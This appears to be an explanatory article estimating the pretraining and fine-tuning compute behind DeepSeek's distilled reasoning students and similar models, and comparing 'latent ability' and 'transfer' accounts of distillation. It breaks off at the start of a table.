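# How much pretraining compute do the base models behind distilled reasoning models need?

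## What reasoning distillation is and why the base model matters

Reasoning distillation teaches a small language model (the student) to work through problems step by step by training it on solutions that a stronger model (the teacher) has written out in full. The written-out steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The technique became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a large reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller students trained on its traces.

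Training a student on reasoning traces takes little computation, but nearly every published student started from a base model that a company had already pretrained on 15 trillion or more tokens of text. The quoted cost of distillation excludes that pretraining. How much of it a student needs is an open question, and the answer matters for anyone who hopes to control AI by controlling computing power.

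### How a developer makes a reasoning student

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

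Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a model on a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been prepared for a particular use. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter late stage of pretraining on selected text, often mathematics, code and worked solutions.

Even without a deliberate mid-training stage, a base model's training data may include a good deal of reasoning before fine-tuning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they pretrained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text. They add that the mathematics and code in this data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

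Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model further on chosen examples of the desired output. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual method. The developer collects problems with known answers, has the teacher write a trace and an answer for each, discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. DeepSeek followed this pattern, sampling several attempts per problem and keeping the correct ones. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the students trained on the whole set two or three times.

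An invented example shows what such a trace looks like. Suppose the problem asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. A teacher might write:

> 7 is 5 + 2, so I can work with powers of 2 instead. They leave remainders 2, 4, 3, 1, and then the pattern repeats, so the cycle has length 4. 100 is a multiple of 4, so 7^100 falls at the end of a cycle and leaves remainder 1. Wait, let me check on a small case. 7^4 is 2401, which also leaves 1, so the answer is 1.

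The student's task is to predict this text one token at a time, given the problem and everything in the trace so far. After "so the cycle has length", for instance, it should put a high probability on "4". Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y, r | x)

where x is the problem, r the trace, y the answer and θ the student's parameters, and the sum runs over all the examples. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum of per-token penalties. A student that gives "4" a probability of one half pays 0.69 at that point; one that gives it one in a hundred pays 4.6.

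*MI-Distillation* (2026) calls this the standard next-token prediction objective. Pretraining uses the same objective on different text. The student generates no text of its own at this stage, and it learns to predict the few tokens of the final answer in the same way as the rest of the text.

The student needs only text from the teacher. Older forms of distillation trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each step. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, developers now mostly train on text because companies with closed models rarely release those probabilities and because model families split text into tokens differently.

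Some developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training reinforces the successful ones. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its students, although it expected that RL could improve them substantially. DeepSeek's evidence suggests that RL alone is a poor substitute for distillation in small models. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Their larger models did improve, but a student with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's traces still beat the same base model trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead.

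### Counting the computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a training run uses. It is a quantity of work, so a small cluster running for a year can match a large one running for a month. For an ordinary model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations per parameter per token.

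In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much compute because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, training needs gradients with respect to both the weights (the parameters) and the inputs. A gradient measures how much the error would change if a given number changed slightly. The model uses the weight gradients to adjust the weights and the input gradients to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Computing each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* give the same split.

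Under the 6ND rule, pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the rule.

The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. In a typical model with layers 4,096 numbers wide, reading 4,096 tokens at a time, that work adds about 8 percent, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The share rises in proportion to the length of the text, so the rule somewhat understates the compute needed for very long traces. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, so N should count just those, which in DeepSeek-V3 are 37 billion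 out of 671 billion.

DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, and two or three passes over them make that roughly 10 billion. By the same rule, fine-tuning the model with 10 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Running the teacher also takes compute, but DeepSeek put the creation of its fine-tuning data at only 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices.

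### Two readings of what the fine-tuning does

Some researchers think the traces mostly bring out abilities that the base model already gained in pretraining. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that complex reasoning can emerge from very few examples if the base model has absorbed the relevant knowledge in pretraining and has room to write at length before it answers. They describe the examples as "cognitive templates" that show the model how to use what it already knows.

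"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" argues that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is, and that task difficulty does not by itself set a limit. It points to the growth of mathematical text in pretraining, reporting that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

To demonstrate this, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions. It solved 57.1 percent of AIME problems, compared with 6.5 percent for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. They extend the argument to RL, which they regard as a compute-intensive search for the traces that activate a latent ability.

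Hwang and colleagues suggest a related idea, that the model uses its internal knowledge to fill in steps missing from the training traces. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 traces, then repeated the run with the middle of the long traces cut out. The average score over three benchmarks rose slightly, from 73.5 to 75.2, so the cuts evidently did no harm.

The other school describes distillation as transferring an ability from the teacher to a student that lacked it, through the teacher's traces. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) describe it as transferring knowledge from a large model to a smaller one, and they looked for the part of a trace that makes it effective. Pruning repeated approaches to a problem improved their students. Deleting the mistaken approaches as well made the students slightly worse. They concluded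 that the variety of approaches in a trace matters more than the precision of each step, which would mean that distillation transfers a way of searching for a solution.

*ReJump* (2025) likewise concludes that students inherit reasoning behaviours from their teachers. In its comparison of models with 14 billion parameters, the students explored and checked more than their bases did, but they also overthought and forgot more. A student could therefore score below its base on a standard mathematics test and still do better at the Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations.

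Researchers mix the two vocabularies freely, sometimes within one paper. Luo and colleagues also describe "activating" a model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that R1's ability "can be transferred to smaller models", but conclude from their RL experiments that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) frames the disagreement as a measurable question of whether a student facing an unfamiliar problem follows the teacher's patterns or falls back on those it had before.

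How much pretraining a reasoning model needs depends on which account is right. If fine-tuning mostly draws out what pretraining supplied, the 6 × 10^20 FLOP of fine-tuning in the example above would achieve little without the 6 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining, and a base model with a tenth of that pretraining might improve little when trained on the same traces. If the traces teach the student something new, they could partly make up for a weaker base model, and one pretrained with much less compute might be enough.

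### Compute limits and three claims to keep apart

Agreements that would limit AI by computing power assume that dangerous models need large clusters of chips. Distillation weakens that assumption, because the last step to a capable reasoning model can take very little compute. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that the European Union's guidelines treat a model that can generate text, images or video as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning run above would use less than a hundredth of that. To address this, the guidelines also count the compute of the larger model that a distilled model came from, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That rule works when a company reports how its model was trained, but an inspector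 looking for clusters would see only the hardware in use now. It therefore matters whether a secret developer would need a large pretraining run at all.

People who argue that it would need one often run three claims together.

The first claim, that a student needs a good base model, is about fine-tuning and has some direct support. Luo and colleagues trained several base models on the same R1 solutions to 6,000 mathematics problems. The student built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math then solved 84.4 percent of a standard test set, while the one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 53.3 percent.

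The comparison between Qwen and Llama doesn't show that a good base needs trillions of tokens, since both families were trained on at least 15 trillion and their results still differed widely. Something other than the amount of text caused the difference, and the Qwen model's specialisation in mathematics is an obvious candidate. Well-chosen text may or may not be able to replace a much larger amount of ordinary text. Compute also depends on model size. By the 6ND rule, training on 10 trillion tokens takes a tenth as much compute for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 10 billion.

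The last claim, which concerns access, is that a hidden project would have to pretrain the base itself. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and fine-tune them. DeepSeek did this for its six students and pretrained none of their bases. A hidden project could do the same if it can get a copy, however much compute the original took. Pretraining becomes the limiting step only if all three claims hold, and people often cite evidence for one as if it proved the others.

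## How much computation went into the usual base models

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built its six distilled models on four models pretrained by Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two pretrained by Meta (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for the smallest of these and 6.3 × 10^24 for the largest. Fine-tuning them on R1's traces took 1,200 to 2,200 times less compute.

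The pretraining figures are estimates. For the 8B model, a check based on the hours Meta's chips ran gives a figure almost three times higher. An error of that size would matter to someone planning a cluster, but the two stages would still use very different amounts of compute.

### Estimates from parameters and tokens

Developers put a rounded parameter count in a model's name and often publish the number of training tokens, and the 6ND rule uses only these two numbers. Alibaba enlarged its pretraining dataset from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Meta's model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* gives "15T+" tokens for the Llama 3.1 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion for Qwen3, Alibaba's next family.

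*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to a range of open models, including other developers' small models. The table combines these sources, with the FLOP recalculated from the rounded sizes.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Pretraining FLOP | Source of token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 18 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yang and colleagues |
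| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 18 | 7.6 × 10^23 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 18 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 18 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Meta |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Meta |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 36 | 1.3 × 10^23 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 36 | 8.6 × 10^23 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
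| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 36 | 1.7 × 10^24 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 9 | 5.4 × 10^22 | *ÜberWeb* |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 | 10 | 1.6 × 10^23 | *ÜberWeb* |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 | 11 | 2.0 × 10^23 | *ÜberWeb* |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 | 15 | 2.7 × 10^23 | *ÜberWeb* |
| Trinity Large | 13 active, of 400 | 17 | 1.3 × 10^24 | *ÜberWeb* |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 | 1 | 4.8 × 10^22 | *ÜberWeb* |

This section uses Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The Instruct model is not strictly a base model, because Meta had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions before DeepSeek used it.

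Differences in the number of training tokens explain much of the variation in compute. Qwen3-0.6B is less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, but it was trained on more than twice as much text, so its pretraining took almost a fifth as much compute. The DatologyAI model is as large as Llama 3.1 8B but took a fifteenth of the compute, because its developers trained it on only one trillion tokens.

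These token counts are far higher than those that would give the best model for the same pretraining compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than is "compute-optimal" because a small model with extra training performs better for what it costs to run. For the 8B model's 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, Meta's fitted formula for the optimal number of tokens gives, very roughly, one to two trillion tokens and a model of 60 to 90 billion parameters. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 8B therefore partly reflect a commercial interest in making the model cheap to run, and don't measure what a reasoning student requires.

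Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families show the same trade-off between size and data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 4B, 8B and 14B base models of Qwen3 perform about as well as the 7B, 14B and 32B models of Qwen2.5. Each newer model has roughly half the parameters of the older one but was trained on twice as many tokens, so pretraining compute hardly changed. Qwen3 8B took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen2.5 14B took 1.5 × 10^24. Qwen3 did better on some science, coding and reasoning tests, though, perhaps because Alibaba had also improved the data.

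The token column is more reliable for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5. Alibaba states that all the Qwen3 models went through the same three stages: more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and then hundreds of billions from long documents. For Qwen2.5, the 18 trillion figure is the size of the dataset, and the smaller models may have been trained on less of it. Google, for example, trained the 27B version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B version on 2 trillion. If Alibaba did something similar, the compute estimate for Qwen2.5-1.5B would be several times too high, but the estimate for the 32B model would probably still hold.

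### Estimates from chip time

A company that reports how long its chips ran makes a second estimate possible:

C ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, which is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers seldom publish their utilisation and anyone estimating from chip time usually has to assume a value.

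Meta's card reports 1.46 million hours for the 8B model on the H100, an Nvidia chip that many companies use to train AI. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Meta achieved a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent in that format with its 405B model, so 40 percent is a reasonable first guess for the smaller ones. For the 8B model this gives

1.46 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

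which is 2.9 times the 6ND estimate. The two methods agree much better for Meta's larger models.

| Model | H100-hours (millions) | FLOP from chip time, at 40% | FLOP by 6ND | Ratio | Utilisation at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 35% |

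Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405B model, which matches the 6ND figure. The remaining discrepancy is small enough for ordinary losses to explain. Faulty chips alone interrupted that run 148 times, and idle chips may still count toward the total chip-hours.

Part of the gap for the 8B model comes from attention, the computation that relates tokens to one another, which the 6ND rule omits. NVIDIA counts 4.74 × 10^14 operations for this model to train on a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 20 percent more than the rule gives. Meta also added a late stage with sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, where the rule underestimates the computation by much more. The "15T+" figure could also mean somewhat more than 15 trillion tokens.

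Side experiments probably don't account for the rest of the reported hours. To judge new data sources, Meta took half-trained copies of the 8B model and trained each on another 40 billion tokens. One such test takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the model's pretraining, so Meta would have had to run hundreds of them, and count them all in the reported hours, to make up the difference.

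Later fine-tuning doesn't look like the main cause either. When Meta first released Llama 3 in April 2024, it had only the 8B and 70B models, and Meta reported 7.7 million H100-hours for pretraining both. The July model card gives 8.46 million for the same two sizes. The extra 0.76 million hours could cover the long-sequence stage and some fine-tuning. But unless nearly all of it went to the 8B model, most of that model's 1.46 million hours were already included in the April total.

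That leaves low utilisation as the most likely explanation. Meta's published utilisation figures are for the 405B model, and it trained the smaller models on clusters with a different kind of network. The 8B run also used less than a twentieth as much chip time as the 405B run, so Meta's engineers may have had little reason to optimise it.

A small model can train much faster than Meta's reported hours imply. In NVIDIA's benchmark, a server with eight H100s trains Llama 3.1 8B at 94,466 tokens per second, or a trillion tokens in about 122 days. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 350,000 H100-hours, a quarter of what Meta reported. Part of the advantage comes from FP8, an 8-bit number format that doubles the chip's peak speed but reduces precision. A short benchmark on one server also avoids the failures and network delays of a long run on a large cluster. The figure is optimistic,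 but a careful developer could hope to approach it.

The factor of 2.9 is just within the margin of error Epoch AI gives for its most confident estimates, which is a factor of three either way. The better estimate of the 8B model's pretraining compute is 7 × 10^23 FLOP (or nearer 9 × 10^23 with NVIDIA's fuller count), because it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation. Estimates of how long a given cluster would be busy should allow for anything from 350,000 to 1.5 million H100-hours.

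### Compute outside the estimates

The two smallest of DeepSeek's students started from Qwen2.5-Math. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text. For the 7B model, a trillion tokens adds 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6 percent on top of the figure in the table. The total may be a slight overestimate, because Alibaba started the previous generation's mathematics stage from copies saved partway through general pretraining. If it did so again, the Math models were trained on less than 18 trillion tokens of general text.

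Six percent is little compute for the improvement it seems to have produced. The 7B Math base scored 55.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the general-purpose Qwen2-72B, ten times its size, scored 51.1. If the larger model was trained on all 7 trillion tokens of the older dataset, its pretraining took more than three times the smaller model's total compute.

A larger omission is the computation used to train the bigger models that a small model learned from. Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest figure in the table after DatologyAI's, at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but this excludes the training of two larger models. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper that used Llama 3.2 1B to predict defects in 3D printing, describes how Meta incorporated the next-token scores of the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models into the 1B model's pretraining, as in older forms of distillation.

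To produce those scores, the larger models have to read the text, which takes only a forward pass. If both of them read all 9 trillion tokens, that alone took

2 × (8 + 70) × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 26 times the 1B model's own figure. Meta may have used the larger models on only part of the text, in which case the cost would be lower. Either way, Meta first had to pretrain them, which took another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer starting with nothing could not reproduce this model for 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

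Generating synthetic text also takes computation that pretraining figures leave out. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and code, to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and programs for Qwen3. It obtained trillions more by using one model to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean it up. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the whole pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B. Alibaba may have used smaller models, and it could spread the computation over the eight models in the Qwen3 family. A project that wanted a single small base model would have to do all of that computation for one model, unless it found existing synthetic text of similar quality.

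When Epoch AI totals the training compute of a model built on a pretrained base, it includes the base's compute. By that convention, Qwen2.5-Math-7B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, including general pretraining. The convention is harder to extend to synthetic text, because one dataset can be used to train any number of later models and there is no obvious way to divide the compute used to generate it among them.

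### The compute used by distillation

In two or three passes over DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples, each student processed between 8.6 and 12.9 billion tokens. For the 32B student the 6ND rule gives

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 8.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

for two passes, or 2.5 × 10^21 for three. The 8B student took 4 to 6 × 10^20, and the 70B student 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^21.

Fine-tuning doesn't change a student's number of parameters, N, so N cancels and the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning compute equals the ratio of the tokens. This ratio is between 1,400 (18 trillion divided by 12.9 billion) and 2,100 (18 trillion divided by 8.6 billion) for the general Qwen2.5 models, and between about 1,200 and 1,700 for the Llama models. For the Qwen2.5-Math models, the extra trillion tokens of mathematics raise the upper end to 2,200.

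At 40 percent utilisation, distilling the 32B student takes 1,200 to 1,700 H100-hours, or about a day on 64 H100s. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B on the same chips would take more than four years.

Reported training times for other students are consistent with this. *D-CORE* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reason about using software tools, with examples the model had written itself. Generating 40,000 examples took 25 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed. Training on them three times took 11 hours on eight A100s, or 88 chip-hours. Qwen3-14B needed 30 hours for generation and 168 chip-hours for training. After adjusting for the A100's lower speed, Meta used roughly 50,000 times as much chip time to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B as *D-CORE* used to fine-tune a model of the same size.

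Reinforcement learning can use much more compute than distillation. *Glasseek* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, one of Alibaba's newer models, to do web research. Fine-tuning took about 240 chip-hours, and the 100 steps of RL that followed took about 1,536. If the chips were H100s, the two stages together used around 1/800 of the chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. R1's base model, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, nearly as much as Qwen2.5-32B. A developer who can download R1, or a set of its traces, doesn't need to repeat that training.

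The ratio of pretraining compute to distillation compute would shrink if a much shorter pretraining run were enough. With DatologyAI's one trillion tokens instead of Llama's 15 trillion, pretraining would take about 80 to 120 times as much compute as fine-tuning on DeepSeek's examples. The two stages would take equal compute only if the base model were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens.

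## Evidence from students built on existing base models

DeepSeek fine-tuned all six of its students on the same 804,745 examples, so differences in their scores must come from their base models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, nearly half of the examples were mathematics problems and about a quarter were programming tasks.

The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved in one attempt on three tests, averaged over repeated attempts. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

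| Base model | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.0 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

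R1 scored 79.8 on AIME and 97.3 on MATH-500. Even the smallest student scored higher on both benchmarks than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that doesn't write long traces. GPT-4o scored 9.3 and 74.6.

Among the Qwen students, scores rise with size and then level off. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 27 points on AIME, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 3. Alibaba pretrained these base models on much the same text, so most of the difference probably comes from size, although the two smallest also trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics.

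Pretraining compute predicts a student's performance less well across model families than within one. Llama 70B took about four times as much compute to pretrain as Qwen2.5-14B, but their students scored almost the same on AIME. The Llama student led by 6 points on GPQA Diamond, so the extra compute may have given its base model scientific knowledge that a mathematics exam doesn't test.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples or fewer

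Other researchers soon got large improvements from far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-following version of the 32B model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the *s1* authors, gives further details about *s1*. Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google model, generated the traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which is roughly 1/350,000 of the base model's pretraining compute. It raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 and the MATH-500 score from 84.0 to 92.6. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain.

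Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the AIME score to 57 without more training. Whenever the model was about to finish, they added "Wait" to its output, which made it continue and often correct a mistake.

The 817-example study by Ye and colleagues used the same starting model. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1, and its MATH-500 score from 79.4 to 94.8. The two groups reported starting AIME scores 10 points apart for this model, a gap of about three problems, so small differences between such studies mean little.

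Ye and colleagues compare their AIME score of 57.1 percent with a weak baseline of 6.5 percent. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath dataset, which made it worse than before. When they used 114,000 traces written by R1 instead, the model scored 50.2 percent. Careful selection therefore added about 7 points, or two problems, though it also needed less than a hundredth of the data.

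Ye and colleagues relied on strong reasoning models for that selection, using R1 and DeepSeek's 32B student to discard problems that were too easy and to generate many candidate solutions. When students were trained on solutions to 500 of the problems, those given the best-organised and most thoroughly checked solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those given the poorest.

For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, attempt 50 problems from an online mathematics forum 512 times each. They kept one correct trace per problem, then fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on random subsets of 10 to 50 traces. A subset of 20 contains about 70,000 tokens. Each of the 50 training steps used the whole subset, so with 20 traces the model processed about 3.5 million tokens,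 compared with 18 trillion in pretraining.

Du and colleagues tested the students on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT math competitions. They counted a model as reasoning if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that doesn't write long traces. That model solved 11.7 percent of the problems in one attempt. The student solved 17.1 percent after training on 20 examples and 19.3 percent after training on 50. By this definition, 20 examples were enough to make a reasoning model, though it still failed on more than four-fifths of the problems.

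Other kinds of examples didn't work. Du and colleagues asked experienced competition solvers to write out their thinking on the same 50 problems, and revised the solutions three times to make them more exploratory, with headings such as "But wait...". Students trained on any of the four versions solved between 3.9 and 5.5 percent. The student trained on thousands of solutions from a non-reasoning model reached only about the level of the 72B model.

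### The argument that the ability was already there

Yang draws the strongest conclusion from these results, that the student must have had the ability before training on the traces. A thousand traces cover very little mathematics, and about half of the answers in the *s1* set are wrong, yet the student improves on a wide range of new problems. It can't have learned that much from the traces. The obvious source of the ability is pretraining on trillions of tokens of proofs, programs and scientific arguments.

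According to Yang, fine-tuning teaches a model to write out its existing reasoning as an explicit chain of thought. On this view, no later training, whether distillation or RL, can bring out an ability the model did not gain in pretraining.

Ye and colleagues tested their version of this claim by changing the base model. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, from an earlier Alibaba family, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as their main model, but it scored 10.0 on AIME and 60.4 on MATH-500, compared with the main model's 57.1 and 94.8.

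Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The amount of data had also grown, so their experiment can't separate the effects of quantity and content. It is still good evidence that something in pretraining matters a great deal when the fine-tuning set is small.

Experiments that train students on traces with wrong answers also support the idea that students already have most of the knowledge they need. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained one set of students on the 22,222 traces that reached the right answer and another on the 25,778 that didn't. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong answers were 97.7 percent as accurate as the others.

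Students trained on wrong answers also improved on the problems those answers came from. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 points when it was trained on correct traces. A student that memorised the content of its traces should have got worse.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on only 444 problems, all of which it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Since it could already solve the 444 problems, the gain is unlikely to come from learning new facts about particular problems.

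Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the wrong traces were nearly right, with sound steps and a slip in arithmetic or counting. Their conclusion is also narrower than Yang's. They think distillation mainly teaches methods of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, which the student then applies to knowledge it already has. Training on wrong answers can show that the knowledge came from pretraining, but not whether the methods did.

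Several results are hard to explain if fine-tuning only changes how a model presents its reasoning. When Du and colleagues put the same 20 traces in Qwen2.5-32B's prompt instead of training on them, the model solved only 5.4 percent of the problems, so seeing examples of the format was not enough. The failure of the human-written solutions is also puzzling, since they showed careful reasoning at similar length. QwQ is also an Alibaba model, so its traces may have been closer to text to which the student already assigned a high probability.

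The number of examples also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues reached 50.0 on AIME with 1,000 traces, while a student of the same size reached 72.6 with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The 23-point gap isn't purely an effect of quantity, because the two groups used different teachers and DeepSeek started from the plain base model. But DeepSeek's larger set evidently gave the student something that the small set didn't.

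Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B bases, and neither did clearly better than the 72B model. But DeepSeek's student built on the same 14B base scored 69.7 on AIME. This fits the latent-ability account if the 14B model had the ability all along and needed more examples to bring it out. However, if every later success counts as proof of a latent ability, the account can't be used to predict which bases will fail.

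### The same traces on different bases

Yu and colleagues also trained several base models from different families on the same correct traces from Qwen3-4B, first on short traces averaging 1,337 tokens and then on long ones averaging 9,062. The table gives each model's average score on five mathematics tests and its pretraining compute, calculated with the 6ND rule.

| Starting model | Pretraining FLOP | Before | After short traces | After long traces |
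|---|---|---|---|---|
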